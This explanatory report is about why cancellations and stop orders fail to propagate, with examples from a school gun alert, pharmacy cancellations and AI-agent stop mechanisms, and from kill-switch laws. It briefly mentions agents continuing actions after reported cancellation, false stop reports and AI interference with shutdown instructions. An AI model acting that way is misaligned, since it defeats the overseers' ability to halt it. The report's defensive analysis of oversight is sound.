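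### Who knew what at Kenwood High School

The county's schools use Omnilert, AI software that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. The student, Taki Allen, was outside with friends after football practice and had a bag of Doritos. According to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, thought the object was a gun and forwarded the image to the school district within seconds.

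The decision then lay with the district's safety staff. If they validate an alert, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody should do anything further. Principals and some other employees also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The procedure and the following times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

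- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issues the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

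Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. They allege that officers set out at 7:21 and handcuffed all four of them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. (CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* mentions the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline shows that it came first.)

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and counted 15 recipients of the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, as The Baltimore Banner reported. Omnilert maintains that everyone who received the alert was also told of the cancellation. The published accounts give this picture:

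| Who | News of a gun | News of the cancellation | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety officials and the police facilitator | The alert | They decided it themselves | Cancelled the alert |
| The principal | A text message with a link to a video | A text message, which she noticed only after police had cleared the grounds | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| The other recipients, mostly police | The alert | A notice, according to Omnilert | No action in the district's timeline |
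| The school's police officer | An image from the principal, according to the lawsuit | None from the principal | Called the precinct |
| The officers who came | A report of a person with a weapon | None in the district's timeline | Searched Allen at gunpoint |

The cancellation apparently reached the principal's phone in time. She had opened the link and paused the video to enlarge the image, and the inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the second text message. The principal also tried to contact safety staff.

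The students' lawyers instead claim that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. She would have had to know about the cancellation to override it, and by the inspector general's account she didn't. The difference affects the remedy, because a rule about who may override an alert doesn't help a principal who believes the alert still stands.

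The district responded mainly with training and reminders, including telling administrators with concerns to contact a senior safety or school official directly. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app rather than in text messages. Putting the word "cancelled" across the image itself would probably help more, because anyone studying the image would have to see the decision.

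Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its software couldn't enforce this, because the principal's report to the police didn't go through it.

### The number of recipients

The inspector general asked the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts. If each recipient had a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation in time, independently of the others, all 15 would notice only about 46% of the time (0.95^15). The other 54% of cancellations would leave at least one person still believing that someone has a gun. With three recipients, that share would be about 14%.

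Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that fewer recipients mean fewer misunderstandings. By his account, the district hadn't had a false positive, so its approach had not yet been tested in a case like Kenwood's.

Sending alerts to fewer people is risky if the gun is real, because a principal in the building can warn others before the police arrive. But fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County since 2023 required a call to the police. The district could send the first alert only to its safety staff, then alert the principal if the staff validate it or if nobody has reviewed it after a minute. The review at Kenwood took about two minutes, so the principal might still have received the alert with a one-minute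 limit, but a three-minute limit would have kept it from her. However, each extra minute would also delay the principal's warning when the safety staff are unavailable.

### Copies that nobody tracks

A sender can cancel an alert only for the people it knows about. If the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot, as the lawsuit alleges, the image was not linked to the alert's current status. The inspector general also said that once police are involved, the district loses control over alert notifications, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

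Databases produce such copies automatically. Suppose a police force puts a stolen car's number plate on a watch list, and 40 other forces copy the list to the cameras in their patrol cars. The owner gets the car back on Tuesday, and the first force deletes the entry. A force that last copied the list on Monday will still stop the owner on Thursday, perhaps at gunpoint. If a force's software adds new entries every night but never removes old ones, the car stays on its list indefinitely. An employee of the first force who looks up the plate will find no entry and conclude that the problem is solved.

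The first force can deal with this by keeping a register of everyone who holds a copy, sending each of them the deletion and following up with those who don't confirm it. Alternatively, the patrol officer can check the original record before stopping the car. The register fails if one force passes the list on to another without reporting it. Checking the original works for any number of copies, but it needs a connection at the moment of action and a rule for when there is none. Browsers faced the same choice between lists and live queries when checking for revoked certificates.

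### Prescriptions that outlive the doctor's decision

Medicine has good measurements of how often cancellations fail. Doctors at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, could send prescriptions to pharmacies electronically, but they could not cancel them electronically until October 2017. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) describes the old procedure, in which a doctor who stopped a drug recorded this in the clinic's own system. Somebody could then phone, fax or write to the pharmacy, but nobody had to.

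Some doctors had no electronic way to send a cancellation, so they typed it into a new prescription. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million prescription messages from a single week for such instructions. These messages are meant to block a drug but are formatted as an allow. Software that sorts messages by type will file each one as another prescription, so the cancellation takes effect only if a pharmacist reads the note.

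CancelRx, the message that UW Health introduced in 2017, travels over the same network as the prescriptions and includes the original order's identifier. If the pharmacy's software finds that order, it deactivates the prescription and notifies the doctor. The message goes out unless the doctor opts out. If the network can't deliver it, the clinic's staff get a notice to contact the pharmacy themselves.

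Chui (2020) compared the records of the clinics with those of UW Health's 15 community pharmacies. Before the change, 34% of the prescriptions that clinics cancelled were also cancelled at the pharmacy, and afterwards 93% were. A second study measured what patients actually received. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* covers 53,298 cancelled prescriptions for 17,451 patients, and counts a drug as dispensed after cancellation if the pharmacy handed it over between one minute and six months later. The two sets of results are:

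| Measure | Before CancelRx | With CancelRx |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that also appeared in the pharmacy's records | 34% | 93% |
| Cancelled prescriptions that a pharmacy still sold | 8.0% (2,162 of 27,171) | 1.4% (369 of 26,127) |

At the old rate, pharmacies would have sold patients about 2,080 of the 26,127 cancelled prescriptions in the later period, roughly 1,700 more than they did. The timing is the only evidence that CancelRx caused the drop, but the drop was immediate and lasted.

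The two rows come from different studies, but the gap between them is large enough to need an explanation. About two-thirds of cancellations never reached the pharmacy's records, yet pharmacies sold only 8% of cancelled drugs. The likely reason is that patients mostly don't collect a drug their doctor has told them to stop taking, so they act as a second check.

That check fails when the patient wants the drug. Watterson and colleagues describe a trick used to get extra controlled substances such as opioids. A patient has the doctor send a prescription to one pharmacy, where an accomplice is waiting, and then asks the doctor to send it to a different pharmacy. The accomplice collects the first supply before anyone cancels the original prescription. The handover at the counter is the commit point, so a cancellation sent after it is too late even if it arrives instantly.

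For controlled substances, Watterson and colleagues estimate that CancelRx raised the share of successful cancellations by 77.7 percentage points. About 30% were already succeeding just before the change, so the actual share could have risen by at most about 70 points. The estimate is higher because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for trends and for the weekly number of cancellations. Chui's figures, which cover all kinds of drugs, give a better idea of the size of the effect.

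Cancellations can also miss untracked copies of a prescription. For *CancelRx implementation*, researchers watched pharmacy staff handle 59 cancellations three months after the launch. CancelRx delivered 48 of them, and in four cases the software couldn't match the message to a prescription. Pharmacists matched those four by hand and explained that the software failed when a prescription had moved to another pharmacy or was more than five years old. If a pharmacist can find no record at all, the clinic receives "No Match Found", which does not show whether another pharmacy still has a valid prescription.

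### Messages that arrive in the wrong order

Suppose the engineering firm approves a payment to a supplier and cancels the approval a minute later. The approval gets stuck in a queue, and the network delivers it again after the cancellation. If the payment software always acts on whichever message arrived last, it will pay the supplier.

The usual remedy is to number the decisions about each payment. The approval is decision 1 and the cancellation decision 2, and the software ignores any message whose number isn't higher than the highest it has received for that payment. The software therefore has to store cancellations of payments it has no record of yet, and keep them until the approval can no longer arrive. Stripe retries undelivered messages for up to three days, so a program that deletes cancellations after one day could still act on an approval that arrives on the second.

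Arrival times can't replace the numbers, and clock times are risky if two computers issue decisions. If an analyst's computer is two minutes slow, a cancellation she sends one minute after the approval will have an earlier timestamp than the approval, and the software will discard it as out of date.

The principal's report at Kenwood was an old message of this kind. The police facilitator had helped to cancel the alert at 7:06, but at 7:17 the police received a phone call describing the situation as of 7:04. With an alert number, the dispatcher could have looked up the latest decision. Instead, the call became a new report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with nothing to link it to the alert that three people had already rejected.

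### Approvals that outlive their facts

An approval can also become wrong without anyone cancelling it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles insurance claims and may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. The payment software still finds an approval on file, so it pays.

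The approval was correct when the agent gave it, and the new estimate is in the file. But nobody sent a revocation, because no part of the system had a record that the approval depended on the estimate.

Bhadane and colleagues propose to keep that record. Their controller stores each approval together with the facts and rules it relied on, including their values and versions. For the claim, these include the $4,800 estimate, the $5,000 limit and the agent's authority to approve. The controller then works as follows:

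1. It adds every new fact to a log that nobody can rewrite.
2. If a new fact changes something that an approval relied on, the controller marks the approval as stale and evaluates the case again.
3. Immediately before the payment, the payment software asks whether its permission is still current.
4. If it isn't, the software holds the payment, here until a senior reviewer has decided.

The approval would still be valid if the claimant's telephone number changed. If the estimate rose to $7,200 and then fell back to $4,800, the old approval would remain stale, and the controller would have to issue a new one.

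For this claim, a simpler gate that compares the amount with the limit just before paying would catch the $7,200 without any record of what the approval relied on, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. The record is more useful when the approval rests on a person's judgement. In another of their examples, a senior underwriter reviews three problems with a commercial property and agrees to insure it. Before the contract takes effect, an inspector reports a fourth problem. The underwriter had the authority, the approval is genuine and no numerical limit has changed, so a gate that checks only these things would let the contract through. With a record of what she reviewed, software can detect that she saw only three of the four problems, although it can't work out what she would have decided if she had seen them all.

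The last check and the action also have to happen as a single step. If the payment software confirms an approval at 12:00:00 and pays at 12:00:02, an estimate that arrives at 12:00:01 can make the payment wrong without the check catching it. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require that no relevant change can enter between the check and the payment. A change must also reach the log before it can make an approval stale, so an estimate that sits unread in an adjuster's inbox has no effect on the approval.

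Bhadane and colleagues ran the controller on 42 cases they had scripted themselves and compared it with a system that never rechecks approvals. In 15 cases, a later change invalidated the approval. The controller held 14 of the approved actions and arranged compensation for the other, which had already taken effect. Because the researchers wrote the cases and the comparison system could not catch any of these changes by design, the result shows only that the controller works as specified. The test did not measure how often approvals go stale in a real insurance company or compare the controller with a plain check before payment.

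The replay doesn't measure one drawback of the controller. If the record of what an approval relied on is too broad, a harmless correction to a file will send a finished case back for review, and if the record is too narrow, the controller will miss a change that matters.

### What an acknowledgement can settle

A messaging system normally logs what it sent, which can differ widely from what people received. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The school's alert system sent a lockdown alert at 11:32 am, one minute before he entered the building. An executive of its maker, Raptor Technologies, said 91 critical notifications, 68 text messages and 136 e-mails went out within seconds, according to Good Morning America.

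These 295 messages don't show how many teachers knew. At least one received the alert at 11:32, but a Texas House of Representatives committee heard that staff didn't reliably receive such alerts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the reasons given in the committee's report: poor Wi-Fi, phones that were switched off or left elsewhere, and computers that showed the message only after the employee had logged in. Staff may also have stopped paying close attention. The school had gone through 47 lockdowns or similar events since February, 90% of them related to "bailouts", in which people flee from a vehicle that police are chasing.

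An acknowledgement, a reply confirming that the recipient got the message, gives better evidence. According to the students' complaint, the principal at Kenwood never acknowledged the cancellation. If the missing reply had set off an alarm, the safety staff would have had 11 minutes to call her. An acknowledgement should require the person to do something, because a phone can confirm delivery without its owner seeing the message.

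But acknowledgements can get lost too. A clinic that hears nothing back from a pharmacy can't tell whether its cancellation or the pharmacy's reply was lost. The pharmacy could ask the clinic to confirm that the reply arrived, but that confirmation might also get lost. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals problem, after two generals who must attack a city together but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture.

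Suppose a doctor wants to move a patient from one blood thinner to another, and two pharmacies supply them. The old pharmacy must stop if, and only if, the new one starts. If both supply the patient, the double dose could cause bleeding, and if neither does, the patient could have a stroke. The pharmacies want fixed rules for exchanging messages that bring about the switch when the messages arrive, leave everything as it is when none do, and never let one pharmacy switch alone. No such rules exist, and the proof is short:

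1. Suppose the rules work, and take a case in which the pharmacies switch after n messages have arrived.
2. Now suppose that the last of those messages, and anything sent after it, gets lost.
3. The pharmacy that sent the last message has received exactly what it received before, so it still switches.
4. The other pharmacy must then switch too, or one would have switched alone. The pharmacies therefore switch after only n − 1 messages.
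5. Repeating the argument removes one message at a time, until both switch although no message has arrived. This contradicts the rules.

The argument applies to any number of acknowledgements, because each new one becomes the last message and could itself get lost.

Sending a message several times still makes failure rare when losses are random. If the network loses one message in ten, it will lose all of five copies only once in 100,000 attempts. In an outage, however, losses aren't random, and the same fault blocks every copy.

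The pharmacies can also give up part of the goal. If a double dose is the greater danger, the old pharmacy stops first and reports this, and the new one starts only when it receives the report. The patient then never gets both drugs, but a lost report leaves the patient with neither until somebody notices. The doctor can make this choice between failing open and failing closed separately for each drug.

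### Permissions that end by themselves

A revocation has to arrive to take effect. A lease avoids this problem because it is a permission that expires unless someone renews it, so the sender can end it without reaching anyone, simply by not renewing it.

Suppose the engineering firm's purchasing agent works under a lease of 60 seconds. A gate outside the agent holds the lease and refuses to start a purchase after the lease has expired. The gate's clock may run up to one second slow over that period, and a purchase takes at most five seconds. The network fails just after a renewal, and the firm then decides to stop the agent:

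| Seconds after the last renewal | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The gate's last successful renewal begins |
| 2 | The firm decides to stop the agent and sends no more renewals |
| 60 | The lease expires on an accurate clock |
| 61 | The lease expires on the slowest permitted clock, and the gate starts no more purchases |
| 66 | The last purchase, which began just before the expiry, is complete |

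In general, activity ends no later than

lease time + clock error + longest action in progress = 60 + 1 + 5 = 66 seconds

after the last renewal. The firm can still send a stop message, which will usually work faster. If the message gets lost, the limit of 66 seconds holds anyway. The firm can also use it to hand over work safely. If it waits 66 seconds before it gives the budget to a second agent, the two can never spend it at the same time, even if the first has been out of contact throughout.

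The limit holds only if the gate counts the 60 seconds from the moment it asked for the renewal. If it counts from the moment the reply arrives, and the reply took 20 seconds, the last purchase could end 86 seconds after the request. The five seconds must also be a real maximum. Several agent frameworks let an action continue after they have reported a timeout, in which case the last term of the sum has no known limit. A program can also freeze between checking the lease and making the purchase. For example, a laptop that goes to sleep at that point may wake up an hour later and carry on with the purchase, so the system that receives the purchase should check the expiry time as well.

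The drawback of a lease is that lost renewals block legitimate work. Suppose the gate requests a renewal every 15 seconds, and the lease expires after three requests in a row fail. If each request independently fails 1% of the time, three in a row will fail about once in a million attempts, or about once every six months for one agent. A company with 1,000 agents would see about six such stoppages a day. A one-minute outage of the renewal server would stop all 1,000 agents at once, including those with urgent work.

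A longer lease survives longer outages but lets a runaway agent do more damage. Suppose an agent makes a $180 purchase every ten seconds:

| Lease | Latest end of activity after the last renewal | Most it can spend in that time | Outage that the lease always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 66 seconds | $1,260 | Almost 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 606 seconds | $10,980 | Almost 9.5 minutes |

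The firm can ease this trade-off by combining a long lease with a spending limit. An agent that loses contact can then keep buying small items for ten minutes but can't spend $10,980.

Expiry also works for watch lists. Each entry could disappear after a week unless the police force that made it confirms that the car is still missing. A recovered car could then cause wrongful stops for a week at most, provided that every copy of the list includes the expiry dates and every camera applies them. But if an overworked force forgets to confirm an entry, a car that is still missing drops off the list.

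If Omnilert's gun alert had carried a visible limit of five minutes, the principal's report at 7:17 would have relied on an alert that expired eight minutes earlier. But expiry needs more care for a gun alert, because treating an expired one as proof of safety could be disastrous if the gun is real and the safety staff are slow. An expired alert should count as unknown and carry an instruction to telephone the safety staff, and to call the police if nobody answers. A screenshot would need to show the expiry time and the same instruction, since the recipient may see nothing else.

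## What do laws and standards require?

Companies that build alert systems or AI agents mostly decide for themselves whether alerts expire and whether agents have a working stop function. A few laws now limit that choice. They differ in who may order a stop, how quickly it must happen and whether anyone checks that it did.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. The provider, which develops the system, has to deliver it in a form that people at the deployer, the organisation using it, can oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to do two things:

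- Under Article 14(4)(d), they can disregard, override or reverse the system's output.
- Under Article 14(4)(e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter who puts a rejected applicant back on the list is using the first power. If she uses the second while the software is sending 500 rejections, the article doesn't settle whether the e-mails already in the queue still go out. It also sets no time limit and doesn't define a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor, adds that the Act leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence.

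Where an AI agent is stopped also matters. Perez lists six places to stop it: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and stopping the agent at only one of them is not sufficient. If the provider stops the model, tool calls already under way may still finish, as they did when the agent frameworks reported a cancellation and the payment still went out afterwards. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that would show what the agent had done.

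A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act adds that a system should not be able to override its built-in constraints. This favours an out-of-band stop, but Article 14 doesn't expressly rule out a stop message that works only if the model complies.

No public authority can stop an AI system directly. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay". The authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within a set period of up to 15 working days.

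Article 14 has no general rule for unknown states. It doesn't require a system to report that it cannot decide, or specify what happens if the overseer doesn't respond. But if a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An unconfirmed match is therefore treated as a block. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do particular harm.

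### When the EU rule applies

Providers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for many high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed them:

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
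| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

An employer that buys hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without a stop button, if its design changes little. The regulation also moves machinery to a list of products that the AI Act leaves mainly to product-specific laws. Factory robots will still need emergency stops, but under the EU's machinery rules.

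### Two minutes in California

California's rules for self-driving vehicles set time limits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules four months after the San Francisco blackout in which Waymo's cars stalled. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces two limits that concern emergencies.

The first limit gives a company 30 seconds to respond when a first responder, such as a firefighter, calls. During the blackout, one caller waited 53 minutes. The limit doesn't cover moving the car, so the car may still be in the way when the call ends. The rules also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override, which should help when a car has lost its connection and can't receive remote instructions.

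The second limit concerns orders to clear an area. The California Legislature (2024) gave emergency officials the power to issue these orders from 1 July 2026. An order works as follows:

1. A local emergency official sends the company an electronic message that marks the area.
2. The company receives the message, and the two minutes begin.
3. The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area, which it must do before the two minutes are up.
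4. Cars inside the area drive out, and the others stay away.

The two-minute limit therefore applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that a draft went further than the law, and the department changed the wording so that a company "must issue direction to its fleet". The cars still have to leave, and the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't.

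Suppose an official sends the message at 9:00 and a network fault delays it until 9:06. The company instructs its cars at 9:08, and the last one, stuck behind a fire engine, gets out at 9:25. The company has met its deadline, although the firefighters waited 25 minutes. It makes sense for the first deadline to apply to the instruction, since a company controls when it sends one but not whether a fire engine is blocking the road. If the company also had a deadline for reporting which cars are still inside, the official would learn whether the order had worked.

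The official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it. The order ends automatically, so nobody has to remember to reopen the street. But if the official is busy with a growing fire and forgets to extend the order, the cars may return.

Neither limit applies to the questions that cars send to their company's remote staff, and those questions caused the backlog during the blackout. Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised, so the state should at least learn how often this happens. The rules may change. According to the law firm Covington, the Teamsters union in California has promised legal action, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules.

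### Seven binding rules out of 40

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards, company policies and other documents for governing AI, and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in seven:

| Law | What it requires or permits | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in stop function, suspension by the deployer, and withdrawal or recall | For suspension, the deployer has reason to think there is a risk |
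| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of government agencies can request an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a violation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can order a suspension | A serious incident |
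| China's measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct violations |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop the service, and regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content |

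Only the EU AI Act, the first Korean law and the Vietnamese law cover stopping the AI system itself. The others cover stopping a service or one customer's use of it. None of the seven fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

The share of seven in 40 depends on the counting method. Thirteen of the 40 are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would give seven in 28. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so the survey excludes California's robotaxi rules, even though their two-minute limit is much tighter than 96 hours.

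Most of the triggers in the table apply only once somebody has found a danger or a violation. If a company's monitoring breaks down and nobody knows whether the system is working safely, it isn't clear that any of them applies. Under the EU's wording, a deployer could perhaps treat the broken monitor as a reason to suspect a risk. But Perez points out that the deployer judges this for itself, largely from instructions that the provider wrote.

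### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also examined what happens in practice, using 1,480 cases from the public AI Incident Database. After setting aside 80 to develop the method, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Each model read the database's summary and up to eight reports on each incident, without access to the other model's answers. The models had to answer three main questions:

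1. Was the AI system central to the harm? This removed 187 incidents and left 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Was a stop available or at least possible, and if it was only possible, was the missing element technical or legal?

The models agreed on the first question in 91% of cases, on the second in 80% and on the third in 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because most incidents have the same answer to the second question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on the second question and 0.32 on the third. Perez decided some of the disputed cases personally and settled the rest by rules fixed in advance, resolving the closest calls against the study's own argument. Perez then rechecked 24 difficult cases the models had agreed on and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake.

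| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in time | 32 |

So nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. This isn't the failure rate of stop signals, because it includes cases where nobody tried to stop the system or the harm was over in a moment. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. The database also contains few cases in which a block prevented harm, because people rarely report them.

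### Missing powers and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez calls the gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make others use them. For example, US courts kept using COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics documented its errors. The gap is technical if nobody had built the means. For example, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky, so nothing triggered the brakes.

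| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

When Perez sorted the same incidents by autonomy, the legal share was 87% for systems that don't act on their own and 14% for agents, which here include self-driving cars and robots.

The high legal share for informational harms depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to classify deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 counted as technical instead, the overall legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. That assumption is extreme but not absurd, because Perez acknowledges in the instructions that platforms can't reliably screen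 out such content in advance.

The result for physical harms and agents depends less on this rule but rests on few cases. Only 35 of the 632 incidents involved agents. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Among the 51 technical gaps behind physical harms, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez also made this comparison after seeing the data and had not preregistered it. The result fits Khan's finding that agent frameworks often can't stop an action under way, but it is weak evidence of how often an office agent would continue despite an attempt to stop it.

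### Voluntary guidance from NIST and ISO

MANAGE 2.4, a provision of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, asks organisations to have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't match its intended use, and to give people clear responsibility for doing so. As Perez notes, the mechanisms should be "in place and applied", so a written plan isn't enough. But the framework is voluntary, and this provision sets no time limit. It covers systems that have visibly gone wrong and gives no rule for what to do when an AI system's decision is missing.

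ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification from two international standards bodies, comes closer to dealing with unknown states. It covers controllability, including whether a controller can observe an AI system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, and how to react to uncertainty during that transfer. A robotaxi waiting for a remote agent's answer is in this position. The specification is voluntary too, and isn't among the 40 documents in Perez's survey.

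### A US power to order a shutdown

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets an authority halt a running system, but in June 2026 the government stopped two models with an export-control order. The order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it failed closed by withdrawing both models from everyone, according to Perez. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

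The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would create a specific power. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and in early October it was still with a subcommittee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would initially cover companies that earned at least $500 million in a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also lists the ability to slow systems down as a requirement, but the bill only requires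 the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider it.

The Secretary could order such steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its operating data, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. This check matters because the tests of agent software showed that a report that something has stopped can be false. Violating an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

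Under the bill, the Secretary must determine that an incident has happened before issuing an emergency order, so suspicion would not be enough. While the facts are unknown, the system can keep running unless the company stops it. Once an order is in force, the default reverses. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stands in the meantime, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't reply within five days.

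## How can anyone show that a block or a stop will work?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to confirm that they had carried out a shutdown order, and the government to check. Both steps come after the emergency has begun. A company that wants to know beforehand whether its stop works has to estimate how often the stop could fail, and then test it.

### Five links at 99%

A decline in the engineering firm's payment system depends on five links. The model scores the payment, a rule turns the score into a decline, the server sends the reply, the processor reads it, and the processor refuses the payment. If each link works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works with probability

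0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99^5 ≈ 95.1%.

About one in 20 bad payments would get through, even though each link seems reliable on its own. Adding small failure rates gives nearly the same answer, here 5%. Lundteigen and Rausand use this shortcut in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* for industrial safety systems, where a sensor, a logic unit and a valve all have to work.

Independence matters little in this calculation. If one fault always broke all five links together, the chain would work 99% of the time, and no pattern of failures can push it below 95%. The assumption matters far more for backups. Suppose the firm can stop its purchasing agent with a stop button or by freezing the agent's card, and each method fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both methods fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But employees may need the same login server for both.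 If such shared faults cause 10% of each method's failures, the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.108%,

which is almost 11 times higher. A third method behind the same login would hardly help, because the shared fault alone contributes 0.1%.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues estimated this shared fraction from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They suggest 12% for shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% for both. They conclude that earlier predictions for systems with backups may have been too optimistic. The fraction varied widely between installations, so a company can't simply adopt someone else's figure. It could be much higher for software, since two copies of a program contain the same bugs.

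### What 300 clean tests support

If a stop fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n.

The firm's rule declines about 20,000 payments a year, so the bound translates into a number of payments:

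| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Declined payments that could still go through each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

After 300 tests without a failure, the firm can claim a failure rate below 1%, but not a rate of zero. One failure in the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's actions with ten kinds of fault and recorded 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, all drawn from 24 constructed cases. In one set of 100 trials, the response to an action was lost or arrived late. Three simpler versions of the agent's software each repeated the action in 66 trials, and the version with every safeguard never did.

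Those 100 trials reused 12 cases. The bound for the full version would be 3% if the trials were independent, but if the result depends only on the case, the firm has 12 tests and the bound rises to 22%. Xu likewise warns against treating the repetitions as hundreds of separate cases.

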